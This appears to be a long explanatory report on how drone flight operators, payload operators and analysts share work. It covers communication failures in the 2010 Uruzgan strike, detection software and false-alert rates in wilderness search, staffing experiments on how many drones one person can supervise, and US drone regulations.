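Investigators disagreed about this omission. McHale concluded that passing on the analysts' assessments could have prevented the strike. A separate Air Force investigation found that the flight operator had acted responsibly by giving only positions and directions and leaving the ground commander to interpret them. The flight operator's earlier reports that morning weaken this defense. They had described "tactical movement" and possible human shields, so the ground commander had heard the crew's hostile interpretations without the analysts' innocent one.

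### Why the warnings had so little effect

Poor imagery explains part of the error. The camera worked in infrared before sunrise, and a military lawyer who watched the feed later called its resolution "fairly poor". The analysts also confirmed weapons that, according to Holder, did not exist, and they counted no females although several women were in the vehicles. A sharper picture might have prevented these errors, but it would not have led anyone to send the 7:10 warning by radio.

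The expectation of an attack had shaped the search before the Predator arrived. At 4:54, the air controller called the vehicles "bad" and said the team would have to work on getting enough evidence to attack them. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) traces the suspicion to intercepted Taliban messages about an attack, but nothing in those messages identified these vehicles. When the crew saw no rifles, the flight operator suggested that the men were hiding them under their clothes, so the absence of visible weapons could no longer count in the passengers' favor.

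Holder argues that the people involved were so occupied with meeting the conditions for a lawful strike that they never seriously considered whether the passengers were civilians. This fits the air controller's response to a weakened warning about children, which was to ask whether they were old enough to fight. Better relaying alone might not have changed that decision. The analysts shared some of the same assumptions, since their chief screener also found the passengers' dawn prayer suspicious. However, they could check their impression of the vehicles' direction against a map.

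Text chat was poorly suited to a dispute about a blurred figure, because typing "child" did not show the payload operator which figure the analysts meant. A marked still image might have settled the question faster. One advantage of chat was that people elsewhere could read the original words. Members of the separated student crews could all speak to one another, whereas the analysts could raise an objection to the Predator crew's interpretation only with that crew or, by chat, with Kandahar.

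It was also unclear what the analysts could do when the crew disagreed with them. Holder notes that the crew had no authority to alter the analysts' findings, but the crew controlled the radio. Even an analyst who can contact a command post needs to know when to bypass the crew. The chief screener was a civilian contractor, which may have made that harder, but the published testimony is inconclusive.

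### Commanders with the same video

Commanders at Kandahar and Bagram could see the drone's video, so their failures had little to do with lack of access to it. At Kandahar, the officer running the night shift had been in the job for three weeks, and the three more senior officers were all asleep. The night-shift officer watched the feed and acknowledged reports but did not wake anyone. The command post's log has no entries for the two hours after 5:36.

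At about 8:20, the colonel in charge at Bagram phoned Kandahar and pressed for a strike, believing that the vehicles were approaching Khod. A marker on the video showed their direction, but the colonel later admitted missing it. The vehicles were about 5.5 km from Khod when the crew of an AC-130 gunship first saw them. When the helicopters fired, they were 15 km from Khod according to McHale's team, or 21 km according to Holder.

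People also disagreed about how soon the vehicles could arrive. The ground commander estimated 15 to 20 minutes, an officer at Kandahar 35 to 45 minutes, and a helicopter pilot about three hours. Staff at Kandahar had measured a straight-line distance of 12.8 km. To cover that in 15 to 20 minutes, the vehicles would have needed to average 38 to 51 km/h on a straight road. For much of the morning they had rarely exceeded 16 km/h, although they later sped up. A shared map showing a range of arrival times would have helped the ground commander, who had no video.

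The lawyer at the Kandahar command post read the chat printouts and reached the opposite conclusion to the air controller's. The lawyer reasoned that if analysts could recognize a child in such a poor picture, the child must be fairly young. The lawyer advised that there were not enough grounds for a strike, and the command post decided to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. Nobody told the ground commander, who at 8:43 cleared the first helicopters to attack.

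A message from Kandahar might have had to go by chat to Nevada and then by radio to the air controller before the ground commander switched on a satellite phone. This route was slow, but the more basic problem was that the command post had started planning one response without making sure that the person with authority to strike was waiting for it.

### What the investigators could not recover

The change from "two children" to "two possible children" is visible because McHale's investigators could compare what people typed with what they said on the radio. That comparison depends on a sergeant's reading of the chat printout, which Geographical Imaginations cautions may not have been word for word. The sergeant later insisted that every report of children before the strike had been "possible", but none of the messages the sergeant read out contained that word.

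The transcript includes the Nevada crew's private conversation but only the radio calls of people elsewhere, so it shows the crew's assumptions more fully than anyone else's. The ground commander said they had told Kandahar about the coming strike between 8:20 and 8:30. An officer there said the command post would have stopped the strike if its staff had known about it. The available logs end before 7:00, so McHale's team could not determine who was right.

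Interviews cannot establish what the ground commander would have done if told that the analysts thought the vehicles were leaving. One investigation also cannot show how often crews soften or drop analysts' reports, because flights on which a warning prevents a strike rarely lead to such an investigation.

### What the military changed

General Stanley McChrystal, the U.S. commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two others. U.S. Forces Afghanistan announced that McChrystal had approved new training scenarios, standard terminology and a mobile team to train command posts. McChrystal also asked the Air Force to write guidance on using remotely piloted aircraft and to investigate the Predator crew.

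McHale wanted to ban the term "military-aged male" because it had come to imply hostility. McChrystal agreed, but the journalist Nick Turse found it still in use in 2013. A 2012 Army handbook warned that the word "flanking" could also lead to unfounded assumptions about hostile intent. Clearer words would help, but U.S. Forces Afghanistan did not announce a direct link between analysts and ground commanders, or a procedure for handling analysts' disagreements with a crew.

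Such a procedure could require the crew to relay an analyst's report of civilians unchanged and add its own view separately. Analysts should be able to hear the radio call and correct it. If the dispute remains, they should have the authority to ask for a pause, which the ground commander could refuse if troops were under fire. The Los Angeles Times article *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* points out that extra layers of analysts can delay a strike when soldiers are in danger. At Uruzgan, though, more than 90 minutes passed between the warning at 7:10 and the order to attack.

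Similar failures preceded the U.S. drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed a man named Ahmadi and members of his family. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the official review, blamed "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns" during eight hours of surveillance, according to The Intercept (2021). The Intercept did not report who had failed to tell whom, so it is unclear whether video observers had again given a warning that never reached the people ordering the strike. The role of expectation is more clearly similar to that in Uruzgan, because Ahmadi had attracted suspicion partly by picking up a laptop bag and driving a Toyota Corolla, a common car in Afghanistan.

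## Searching for missing people when software scans the video

The analysts at Uruzgan had to pick people out of the drone's video by eye. In searches for missing hikers, software can now mark what may be people, and the payload operator decides which marks to examine more closely. Doing so often requires changing the aircraft's course, so the software's mistakes also affect the flight operator.

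### How wilderness searchers divided the work

Researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah studied this work before such software was ready. In field trials in 2006 and 2007, they placed dummies in the wilderness and searched for them with camera drones weighing about two pounds. *Camera-Equipped Mini UAVs for Wilderness Search Support* (Adams, Cooper and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes gathering imagery from scanning it. Gathering means flying the drone and aiming its camera so that the whole search area appears in the video. Scanning means looking for the person or a clue, such as a dropped jacket. The two tasks conflict because flying faster gives the viewer less time to examine each spot, and going back to check a clue delays the search of everywhere else.

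In *Supporting Wilderness Search and Rescue with Integrated Intelligence*, Lin, Roscheck and colleagues described four roles. The flight operator guided both the aircraft and the camera, so the video analyst did only part of the payload operator's job, interpreting the video to find clues. A mission manager set priorities, and ground searchers checked what the others had spotted.

Cooper and Goodrich (2008), in *Towards Combining UAV and Sensor Operator Roles in UAV-Enabled Visual Search*, explored whether one person could both fly a drone and watch its video. In an informal test, five people watched simulated flights with the map, the video and a marking tool in separate windows. Each flight had 10 visible targets, but people marked an average of 16.35 because they did not realize they had already marked some. Eight other people used a display that projected the video onto the map. They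 spotted targets easily but could not draw the drone's route, even roughly. Someone absorbed in the video can evidently lose track of which ground the video has covered, and checking a separate map takes their eyes off the video.

In the main experiment, 21 people each did both jobs, choosing points for an autopilot to fly to while looking for 10 colored spheres among 300 pyramids. They did worst on almost every measure when the video and map were on separate screens. Cooper and Goodrich speculated that one person might manage both jobs if the autopilot was trustworthy, the targets were easy to detect and the display helped with systematic coverage. They tested no two-person crews, and a sphere is much easier to spot than a hiker under a bush.

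The university's later software addressed some of these problems. It stitched the last few seconds of video into a larger picture, which kept an object in view for nearly a hundred frames instead of a few. It also tied each of the analyst's marks to a place on the ground, so the mark reappeared whenever that place came back into view.

In a November 2009 demonstration, the flight operator was a volunteer searcher with 30 minutes of training and a few hours of simulator practice. The crew found a dummy in under 35 minutes. The flight operator noticed it before the video analyst did, probably because the operator was an experienced searcher and the analyst came from the university. A second person watching the video can help, even if that person's main job is flying.

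### What recent field studies automated

At the University of Colorado Boulder, 34 people tested search software between June and August 2025. Half had never operated a drone. According to Aerospace America, each had 40 minutes to find six orange cones that stood for radioactive debris. They also had to avoid simulated helicopter traffic, listen to radio calls for clues and complete tasks meant to distract them from the camera.

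The software automated flight planning, and participants still had to spot the cones themselves. They had three ways to direct the drone:

- Indicate which kinds of places mattered, and let the software build a map of priorities and plan the flight.
- Set a few waypoints and let the software choose the route between them.
- Steer with a joystick to investigate a particular spot.

The researchers measured how many cones people found, their situation awareness and how complex the task seemed. People who used the priority map did better on all three. Aerospace America gave no figures for the differences and did not explain whether participants chose how much automation to use. If they did, people who were already coping well may have been more willing to try the map. The test supports automating the route, but because each participant did both jobs, it does not show whether a separate payload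 operator would have found more cones.

*Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026), from the same laboratory, reports a test of a related interface with 10 public safety experts. They could sketch areas on a map and add instructions such as "Go north of the neighborhood." The software inferred the experts' priorities about as well as, or better than, an established method, and needed less input from them. The test concerned where to send a drone, which matters because a detector can only find people in places the drone visits.

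*Beyond Platform Type* (Nilsen, Størdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial in October 2024 in which six professional helicopter crews and six professional drone crews searched for volunteers who stayed still in pasture, mixed woodland and dense spruce forest. Drone crews found 73.3 percent of the people in the dense forest, about the same as helicopter crews. Five of the six drone crews had two members. One crew also had a separate operator running detection software on another computer, but the researchers could not draw conclusions about the software from a single crew.

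### What current detectors miss

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) trained three detectors on two collections of search imagery, and they detected between 74.5 and 89.1 percent of people in clear daytime pictures. When it simulated a loss of about 95 percent of the light, roughly a dim dusk, none of the three detected anyone. One detector found only 2 of 759 people in real night pictures, although these showed city streets unlike the scenes it had trained on.

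Strong simulated glare off water raised one detector's false detections from 33 to 655 across 862 pictures, so almost half of its detections were wrong.

Detectors can also produce more false detections on new terrain. A detector gives each possible person a confidence score, and the threshold is the lowest score that triggers an alert. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) set the threshold at one mountain location to allow one false detection per picture. At other locations, the same setting produced as many as three. Clothing also affected detection in their own footage. A person who stayed still in earth-toned clothes was among the 16 highest-scoring detections in at most 7.5 percent of samples. With a bright vest, the figure reached 100 percent at a height of 90 meters.

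The choice of detector can matter more than the terrain. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors that take a written description of what to find. On 4,400 forest pictures with nobody in them, one detector produced about 21 false person detections per picture, while another that the researchers had adapted to the task produced very few.

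A detector that scores well on test images can still perform poorly in a real search. Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker, disappeared in the mountains of southern Nara, Japan, in April 2023, and private drone teams collected 98.9 GB of imagery. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) describes a detector that missed members of the search team and marked rocks and tree limbs as people. The detector had found 84 percent of people in a standard collection of mountain pictures, according to Venkat and Anjali. *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Murphy and Manzini, 2023) reports that three automated methods left only four images with possible signs of a person. The family ended the private search on May 30 without finding Wu-Murad.

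### Why almost every alert can be false

A detector that seems accurate can produce mostly false alerts just because the missing person appears in so few frames. Suppose a search produces 100,000 frames, 10 of which show the person, and the detector flags 90 percent of those 10 and 1 percent of the rest. It gives 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones (0.01 × 99,990), so only about 0.9 percent of its alerts are right.

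The detector is still useful. At two frames per second, 100,000 frames cover almost 14 hours of flight, with an alert every 50 seconds on average. A payload operator who spends 10 seconds on each alert needs about 2.8 hours, a utilization of 20 percent. The real workload could be much heavier. At the same frame rate, one of Venkat and Anjali's better configurations would produce about 77 false detections per minute, many of them repeated marks on the same object.

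The table shows how different changes affect the example. The new detection and review rates are also invented.

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Group every ten frames; each false object fills one group | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Group every ten frames and require three flags; false flags are random | 1 | 1 | About half |
| Raise the threshold, so the detector flags 60% of true frames and 0.1% of others | 6 | 100 | 6% |
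| One reviewer keeps 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Two such reviewers must both agree | 7 | 2 or 3 | 74% |

Grouping frames reduces the number of alerts the payload operator must check and can filter out random false alerts. If a rock triggers ten alerts in a row, combining them saves the operator nine checks, but a missing person's nine alerts also become one, so the share of correct alerts hardly changes. Requiring several flags within a group removes random flickers, but not a rock that is flagged repeatedly. In practice, false alerts include both kinds. When Venkat and Anjali added short-term memory to a small detector for thermal video, false detections fell from 0.20 to 0.11 per frame, a much smaller drop than the table's random case would lead us to expect.

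A higher threshold removes true alerts as well as false ones. Losing three of nine flagged frames may do no harm if the other six show the same person. But frames taken seconds apart are not independent chances to detect someone. If a person is lying still in a brown coat, the detector may miss them in every frame, so flagging 90 percent of the frames that show a person in a test doesn't mean a 90 percent chance of finding that person.

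Some teams prefer a very sensitive setting. DroneXL's *LOC8 Plus Skydio Run Coconino’s AI Search Engine* (2026) describes software that searches for a color the user chooses and flags a frame if even one pixel matches. This works well when searching for a hiker known to be wearing a bright blue jacket, but would be a poor choice for a red jacket in autumn woodland.

A second reviewer can judge only the alerts that reach them. Venkat and Anjali tested a software version of this step, in which a larger program on the ground rescored the first detector's 16 best guesses from each picture. Rescoring raised the share of people detected from 44.9 to 53.7 percent, but the results were too inconsistent to establish its effect on false detections. Sending only 16 guesses also left out some people the first detector had found. The person was among those 16 in 71 percent of cases and among all the guesses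 in 81 percent.

### Tired eyes and empty screens

Without software, someone has to watch the video for hours. In Norman Mackworth's experiments, people watching a radar-type display became markedly less accurate within 30 minutes. The review *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which target detection fell by 15 percent in 30 minutes of a monotonous task. If this is a relative decline, someone who starts by noticing 80 of 100 targets would notice 68 after half an hour. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that the decline usually begins within 15 minutes and can begin as early as 8 minutes into demanding tasks.

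These figures come from other kinds of monitoring, so they are only a rough guide to search video, where the picture moves and a payload operator can zoom in. The Norwegian trial cannot provide comparable figures for search video, because it used smaller areas in dense woodland to keep search times, and therefore fatigue, about equal.

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people watched for hazards around a self-driving ground vehicle and an autonomous drone. They had lower situation awareness and a higher workload with the drone. The study did not compare the start and end of a shift, so it does not show how quickly attention fades. Its results do suggest that rest schedules from ground surveillance may be too demanding for drone crews.

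Detection software reduces the need for constant watching but can lead to automation bias. A payload operator can see that a box around a rock is wrong, but gets no sign when the software has missed somebody. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that detectors missed people altogether more often than they drew boxes in the wrong place. They tested the detectors without human reviewers, so they did not measure how often operators trust a screen with no boxes.

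Before the search, the crew can check the detection software by flying over a team member lying down in dull clothing. If the software does not mark the person, the payload operator knows not to rely on it in that light and terrain. The crew should repeat the check when conditions change. The aircraft can also measure the light and warn both operators when it is too dim for the software to work.

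### Who should look first

Crews can share the work with software in three main ways. To compare them, suppose footage from many searches shows 100 missing people. The software marks 60 of them, and a person watching the same footage without the software would spot 70.

If the software scans the video first and the payload operator looks only at its alerts, the crew can find at most 60 people. If the operator wrongly dismisses one in ten correct alerts, that maximum falls to 54. This arrangement saves the most time and lets the crew send the drone back while it is still nearby.

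In a human-first arrangement, the operator watches the live video without marks and the software scans it afterward. If their misses are unrelated, together they could find 88 of every 100 people, because both would miss only 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 percent. But the operator's attention fades, and the software may detect people after the drone has landed.

In independent review, the software and a person examine the footage separately before anyone compares results. The potential total is also 88. This method keeps the software's suggestions from influencing the person's judgment and can begin before the flight ends, but it takes the most staff time. The software and the operator may also tend to miss the same people, since both have trouble spotting someone who is motionless and dressed in earth tones. If the software finds only people whom the operator would have spotted anyway, the total stays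 at 70.

None of the studies described here compared these arrangements on the same footage. A sensible compromise during a flight is to let the software scan the video first, while another person independently watches the most promising areas with its marks hidden. In poor light, the crew should instead rely first on people using a thermal camera.

### What the flight operator needs for a second pass

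Checking every alert from the air would take too long. Even if grouping reduced the example's alerts to 101, a two-minute inspection of each would add about 3.4 hours of flying. The university's drones could stay up for at most two hours. The payload operator therefore has to review alerts before asking for another pass, and the flight operator needs to know:

- where the possible person is, as a point on the shared map
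- what the payload operator saw, and how sure they are
- which view would settle the question, including the direction, height and camera
- how urgent it is, for example because the person is moving or the light is fading
- how long the inspection should take

The payload operator can tell the flight operator most of what they need to know in one sentence: "Possible person at point 4, blue jacket, not moving; I need a minute from the south, lower down." The flight operator then has to reply with any limit the payload operator cannot see, such as a low battery or a helicopter nearby, and confirm when the pass will begin.

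Software can shorten the exchange between the analyst and the flight operator. In the system that Lin and colleagues built, the analyst marked a place in the video and the system sent its coordinates straight to the flight operator, who could let the autopilot go there. The flight operator could then resume the interrupted search pattern. With this arrangement, the flight operator still decides where the aircraft goes, and nobody has to read out coordinates.

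The flight operator needs to agree beforehand to any automatic response. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, the operator sets two confidence thresholds, and the drone stops by itself when the software's confidence in a possible target exceeds the higher one. Stopping is reasonable for a drone that can hover and has nothing nearby, but a fixed-wing drone has to circle, which may take it toward a ridge or another aircraft.

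The second pass should use a different view, since the same one may reproduce the same mistake. Flying lower might help the software detect people in bright clothing. In Venkat and Anjali's footage, the standard detector ranked the still person in a vest among its 16 best guesses in at most 33 percent of samples at 117 meters, but up to 95 percent at 60 meters. Under trees, a thermal camera may be a better choice. Venkat and Anjali cite an earlier drone that found 38 of 42 hidden people by combining thermal images from many positions, flying at about 35 meters and only 1 meter per second. The flight operator needs to know when the payload operator wants this kind of pass, because it uses much more battery than a quick look.

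Another aircraft or a ground team can sometimes check possible clues. *Human-UAV Collaborative Search with Concurrent Flights and Re-Tasking* (2022) describes a system in which one drone surveys an area and a second inspects the points a user marks. Adams and colleagues described searches in which a ground team kept pace with the drone and examined possible clues. The drone could then continue its route or circle to guide the team.

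The payload operator should also request another pass over places that the video didn't show clearly enough for either the operator or the software to spot a person, even if there was no alert. Lin and colleagues developed a map that estimates how well the video has covered each place, based on distance, viewing angles and how many times the camera captured it. When software scans the video, such a map should also account for light and glare. Otherwise, the flight operator may mark a dark gully as searched when the software had no realistic chance of detecting anyone there.

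## Few supervisors, many drones: staffing experiments and aviation rules

In a remote operations center, a few people supervise many largely automatic drones, which may be flying hundreds of miles away. For example, a power company might keep a drone at each of 40 substations and have three people on duty. The center has to decide how many drones each person can handle and which part of the work they do for each one. It can divide the work by aircraft, so that each person supervises the flights and watches the video for their own drones, or by function, so that one person supervises all the flights while the others watch all the video.

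How many drones one person can handle depends heavily on the task. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, reported four studies in a laboratory set up like a military drone control room. They concluded that an experienced operator could "supervise" up to 15 drones, which meant checking the condition of the aircraft, but could "control" no more than three, which meant directing the mission and the cameras while software did most of the flying.

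### Monitoring the condition of 15 drones

The figure of 15 comes from the first study, in which five men with four to seven years' experience with military drones monitored simulated aircraft for faults. The researchers improved the display in steps, then increased the number of drones.

| Display | Number of drones | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readings for one drone at a time, compared with a paper checklist | 5 | Five minutes to check each drone; operators exhausted within an hour |
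| All drones on screen, with warnings beside abnormal readings | 5, then 10 | Two minutes to check each drone; most faults noticed in about 5 seconds |
| Readings grouped into four categories | 10, rising to 20 | Operators felt they were losing control at the 17th drone |
| One icon per drone on a map, with an alert for leaving the route | 10, rising to 20 | Operators coped with 15 to 17; they noticed route errors in 5 seconds instead of three minutes |
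| Graphs of each reading over time | 10, rising to 20 | Operators usually found a fault's source in under five minutes instead of 13, but coped with only 10 drones |

The last two rows show the difference between noticing a fault and working out its cause. With the graphs, operators could diagnose faults much faster, but they spent more of their time on diagnosis and had less for the other drones. A center that expects its staff to diagnose faults should therefore plan for closer to 10 drones each than 15, even if they have no other duties.

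The operators also depended on the warnings. At two minutes per drone, a full check of 15 drones takes half an hour, so a fault that triggers no warning could go unnoticed for that long. This reliance is a form of automation bias, and it gets worse as the fleet grows because the operator has less time to check each drone that seems healthy.

The same five men used every version of the display, with at least a month between versions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. But practice is unlikely to explain why they noticed route errors 36 times faster once they had an alert for such errors.

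### Using the cameras of two or three drones

In the second study, ten experienced operators had to use the drones' cameras, first to follow a vehicle through a simulated city with either one drone or a linked pair. With the pair, the operator steered one camera and the other drone positioned itself to match. The pair kept at least one camera locked onto the vehicle 42 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for a single drone. Many operators used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close-up, so the second drone gave them another view of the same scene without adding a separate job.

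Seven of ten operators gave up when they had to handle three drones with separate jobs: guarding a building with several entrances, following a suspicious vehicle and scanning a shoreline. The other three completed the task with some success. Each attempt lasted only four minutes and included eight events.

The limit of three drones is therefore generous. It fits a later study in which operators had extra software and all the cameras watched one building. Porat and colleagues recommended that, in practice, each person normally control two drones and take on a third when necessary. They thought the same person could monitor up to six if the drones covered related areas.

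### When a team does better than one person

The third study compared one person with a team that had one member per drone. Operators watched a building, reported every vehicle that entered or left, and followed suspicious ones. In some tests, the single operator had software that could move a camera through a list of points, link two drones, or fly a drone wherever its camera was pointed, much as the MIT team had proposed for the Shadow. The teams did not have this software.

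| Arrangement | Missed vehicles leaving | Missed vehicles entering | Duplicate reports | Time for the mission to stabilize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, two drones | 2% | 3% | 15% | 10 min |
| One person, two drones | 2% | 4% | 5% | 6 min |
| One person with extra software, two drones | 3% | 3% | 5% | 2 min |
| Three people, three drones | 1% | 1% | 25% | 13 min |
| One person with extra software, three drones | 3% | 3% | 8% | 3.5 min |

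With two drones, the second person added little. The teams of two found the work calm, even boring, while single operators found it challenging but manageable. With three drones, the team missed significantly fewer vehicles than the single operator, but used three times as many people to catch about two more in every hundred. The extra staff may be worthwhile if a missed vehicle could be carrying a bomb, but probably not for routine work such as counting delivery vans.

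Teams also took longer to settle down. Thirteen minutes matters little in an eight-hour watch but would use up much of a half-hour emergency. Teams also reported the same vehicle more than once, which could make a commander overestimate the number of vehicles. A shared map that marked each vehicle as soon as somebody reported it might prevent many of these duplicates, so teams would probably have done better with software designed for them.

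Neither arrangement worked with four drones. Single operators felt lost among four video feeds, and some ignored one. The teams of four talked constantly, took a long time to coordinate and produced many duplicate reports. Porat and colleagues could not compare the two arrangements properly.

They concluded that one person does better when tasks are similar or the cameras' areas overlap, and that a team does better otherwise. The experiments only partly support this rule. In the third study, the cameras all watched one building, yet the team of three still missed fewer vehicles than one person did. No team attempted the mission with the building, the vehicle and the shoreline, so the advantage of a team on unrelated tasks is inferred from how badly single operators did. The inference is reasonable, since three people can look at three places at once.

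The groups were also small. Eight people took part in the three-drone comparison, enough for only two separate teams of three. How well teammates got along could have affected the results as much as team size did.

### Dividing the work by function

The fourth study comes closest to testing separate flight and payload operators, although it used ground vehicles. Soldiers with experience of remote-controlled robots drove a vehicle along a border fence at 7 km/h, watching for obstacles in its path and hazards on the fence. In the first arrangement, one person drove while another watched the fence. In the second, one person did both. In the last, one person watched the cameras of five vehicles without driving any of them.

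| Measure | Driver and observer, one vehicle | One person, one vehicle | One observer, five vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify an obstacle | 4 s | 7 s | 5 s |
| Obstacles missed | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| Time to identify a hazard on the fence | 3 s | 9 s | 4.5 s |
| Hazards missed | 2% | 5% | 3% |

One person watching five vehicles did better than one person driving and watching a single vehicle. Switching between driving and watching seems to have hurt performance more than watching additional vehicles did. If every vehicle still had its own driver, sharing one observer among five vehicles would reduce the staff from ten people to six, and the observer would miss only about one more event in every hundred.

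The penalty for combining the jobs would probably be smaller with drones that fly themselves, because these vehicles had no automatic navigation and the driver had to look out for holes in the ground. Only three people took part in the second and third arrangements, so the exact percentages mean little. The difference in how long it took to notice hazards on the fence, 9 seconds compared with 3, is large enough to be harder to dismiss.

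Dividing the work also caused delays, because an observer who saw a hazard had to tell the driver, who then stopped the vehicle. For drones that can hover, a center could give the payload operator a "hold here" button that works only within limits the flight operator has set.

### What happens when two things go wrong at once

Neither dividing the work by aircraft nor dividing it by function is better for every kind of event. Suppose three people supervise six drones. If they divide the work by aircraft, each person flies two drones and watches their video. If they divide it by function, one person flies all six, and two payload operators watch three video feeds each. The table gives the chance that two simultaneous events on randomly chosen drones both fall to the same person.

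| Two events at once | Divided by aircraft | Divided by function |
|---|---|---|
| Faults on two drones | 20% | 100% |
| Possible targets on two drones | 20% | 40% |
| A fault on one drone and a possible target on another | 20% | 0% |
| A fault and a possible target on the same drone | 100% | 0% |

Dividing the work by function frees the payload operators from handling flight problems. If a battery warning appears just as a missing hiker comes into view, the flight operator can deal with the battery while a payload operator keeps the camera on the hiker. But this division leaves one person to handle every fault, which is dangerous when the faults have a common cause. A thunderstorm or a network failure could affect all six drones within a minute, and the two payload operators could do little to help unless they had also trained to supervise flights.

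How the work is divided also affects handovers. When it is divided by aircraft, a car that drives from one drone's area into another's passes from one person to the next. The second person has to recognize it among similar cars, and both may report it. A payload operator who watches both feeds can follow the car without a handover. Porat and colleagues designed a display called "Castling Rays" to help with such switches by showing operators which drone has the best view of their target at any moment.

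Shift handovers are harder when the work is divided by function, because the incoming flight operator needs a briefing on all six aircraft, including their batteries, routes and lost-link settings. If the center staggers its shifts, as MQ-9 crews do, the payload operators still know what they were looking for with each drone.

The case for dividing the work by aircraft is stronger when operators are at separate sites. Each person knows both where their drone is going and what they are using it to look for, so a broken voice connection between the sites doesn't stop camera requests from reaching the person flying the drone. A center that divides the work by function sends every such request over that connection, so it should divide the work this way only if it has a second channel or if the payload operators can manage for a while with views the flight operator has already approved.

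The best arrangement may be to divide supervision by function in normal operations and by aircraft in an emergency. In an emergency, the flight operator could keep the drones with problems and give the healthy ones to a payload operator who is qualified to supervise them. This requires people who can do both jobs. According to Porat and colleagues, most organizations already avoid training people for just one part of a mission, because narrow specialists might lack the skills they need when the situation changes quickly. Porat and colleagues still suggested that it might be time for more specialized roles.

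### Six pilots and up to 15 inspection drones

A more recent experiment tested pilots working alone with drones that did nearly all the inspection work themselves. In *FleetScape*, six experienced pilots, five of them licensed in Singapore, each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones. The drones scanned five city buildings with 532 inspection points, and each mission lasted seven minutes. The pilots wore headsets that showed a three-dimensional model of the area and the moving drones.

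The drones flew between inspection points automatically. The pilots sent them to new surfaces, relaunched them after charging, and took manual control when a drone lost its satellite position. Only one drone at a time could be under manual control. The others continued automatically, and if another lost its position, it could hover until the pilot was free.

| Result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
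|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Pilots' rating of their workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The researchers measured awareness by pausing each mission three times, hiding the display and asking questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. Most of the loss of awareness occurred as the number of drones rose from 5 to 10, while output per drone hardly changed. A manager who looked only at completed inspections would miss that the pilots knew much less about the condition of their aircraft.

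The pilots may not be the only reason output per drone dropped at 15 drones. Multiplying output per drone by the number of drones gives totals of about 198, 382 and 482 points for the three fleet sizes. The largest fleet thus covered about 91 percent of the 532 available points, and some drones may have had little left to inspect nearby. The experiment would need a larger area to show whether the pilot or the amount of work limited output.

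With five drones, the pilots had time to choose which building to finish first, but with 15, several let the automation run and responded mainly to alerts. One licensed pilot considered five comfortable and 10 a stretch, and would fly 15 only in a simulator. Others wanted to group drones by building so they could monitor and command one group at a time, which amounts to dividing the work by area even for a single person.

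*FleetScape* had no payload operator. The drones collected data along planned routes, and the pilots used the live video mainly to steer by hand. The findings therefore apply to a center that can wait until after landing to examine the images. If somebody has to spot a crack in time to send the drone back for a closer look, a pilot supervising 10 drones would need a colleague to watch the video.

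### Why a hundred delivery drones is a different job

Plans for delivery drones assign many more drones to each supervisor. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a report the FAA commissioned from three U.S. universities, modeled one person supervising up to 100 drones that deliver packages independently. The supervisor works in a climate-controlled room and, during most of the flight, has no camera picture to interpret for a customer. In the report's other scenario, one person supervises up to 11 drones that start controlled fires along a ridge. The limit is lower because the drones have to coordinate with each other in rough terrain and bad conditions.

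The researchers chose these scenario sizes for modeling, and they do not show that one person can safely supervise 100 aircraft. The researchers listed 38 unexpected events for the delivery scenario and ten distractions. The number of such events in an hour matters more than the number of drones. If each drone needs help once in ten hours and each problem takes three minutes, 100 drones produce ten problems an hour, which take the supervisor 30 minutes to handle. If each drone needs help once in four hours, they produce 25 problems an hour, which would take 75 minutes.

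Earlier research gives little support for such numbers. ASSURE reviewed about 100 publications on people supervising groups of two to 20 vehicles. None was a field study with aircraft flying the kinds of missions companies are planning. Most researchers relied heavily on participants' own ratings of their workload, trust and awareness, and very few measured safety directly, for example by counting collisions, lost aircraft or airspace violations. Participants generally had no drone pilot certificate or other aviation experience.

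The project had planned a simulation with human participants, but in 2021 the researchers dropped it and expanded the computer modeling. They concluded that the FAA would have to resolve further questions before writing substantial rules for one person supervising several drones.

### The rules in the United States, Europe and the United Kingdom

Part 107, the U.S. rule for most commercial flights with small drones, prohibits one person from operating several aircraft at once, though the FAA can waive this limit for a particular operator. A certificated remote pilot in command is responsible for the flight. The prohibition covers people who fly the drone or act as its visual observer. A payload operator who only steers the camera therefore needs no pilot certificate and could watch the video from five drones if each had its own pilot.

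Part 107 does not require the payload operator to be near the flight operator, but it normally requires the drone to stay within sight of the crew. A flight operator in a distant operations center therefore needs a waiver, while a payload operator could work there without one. *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from the training company Pilot Institute, gives the example of a pipeline company that needs 20 separate waivers to keep its inspections going.

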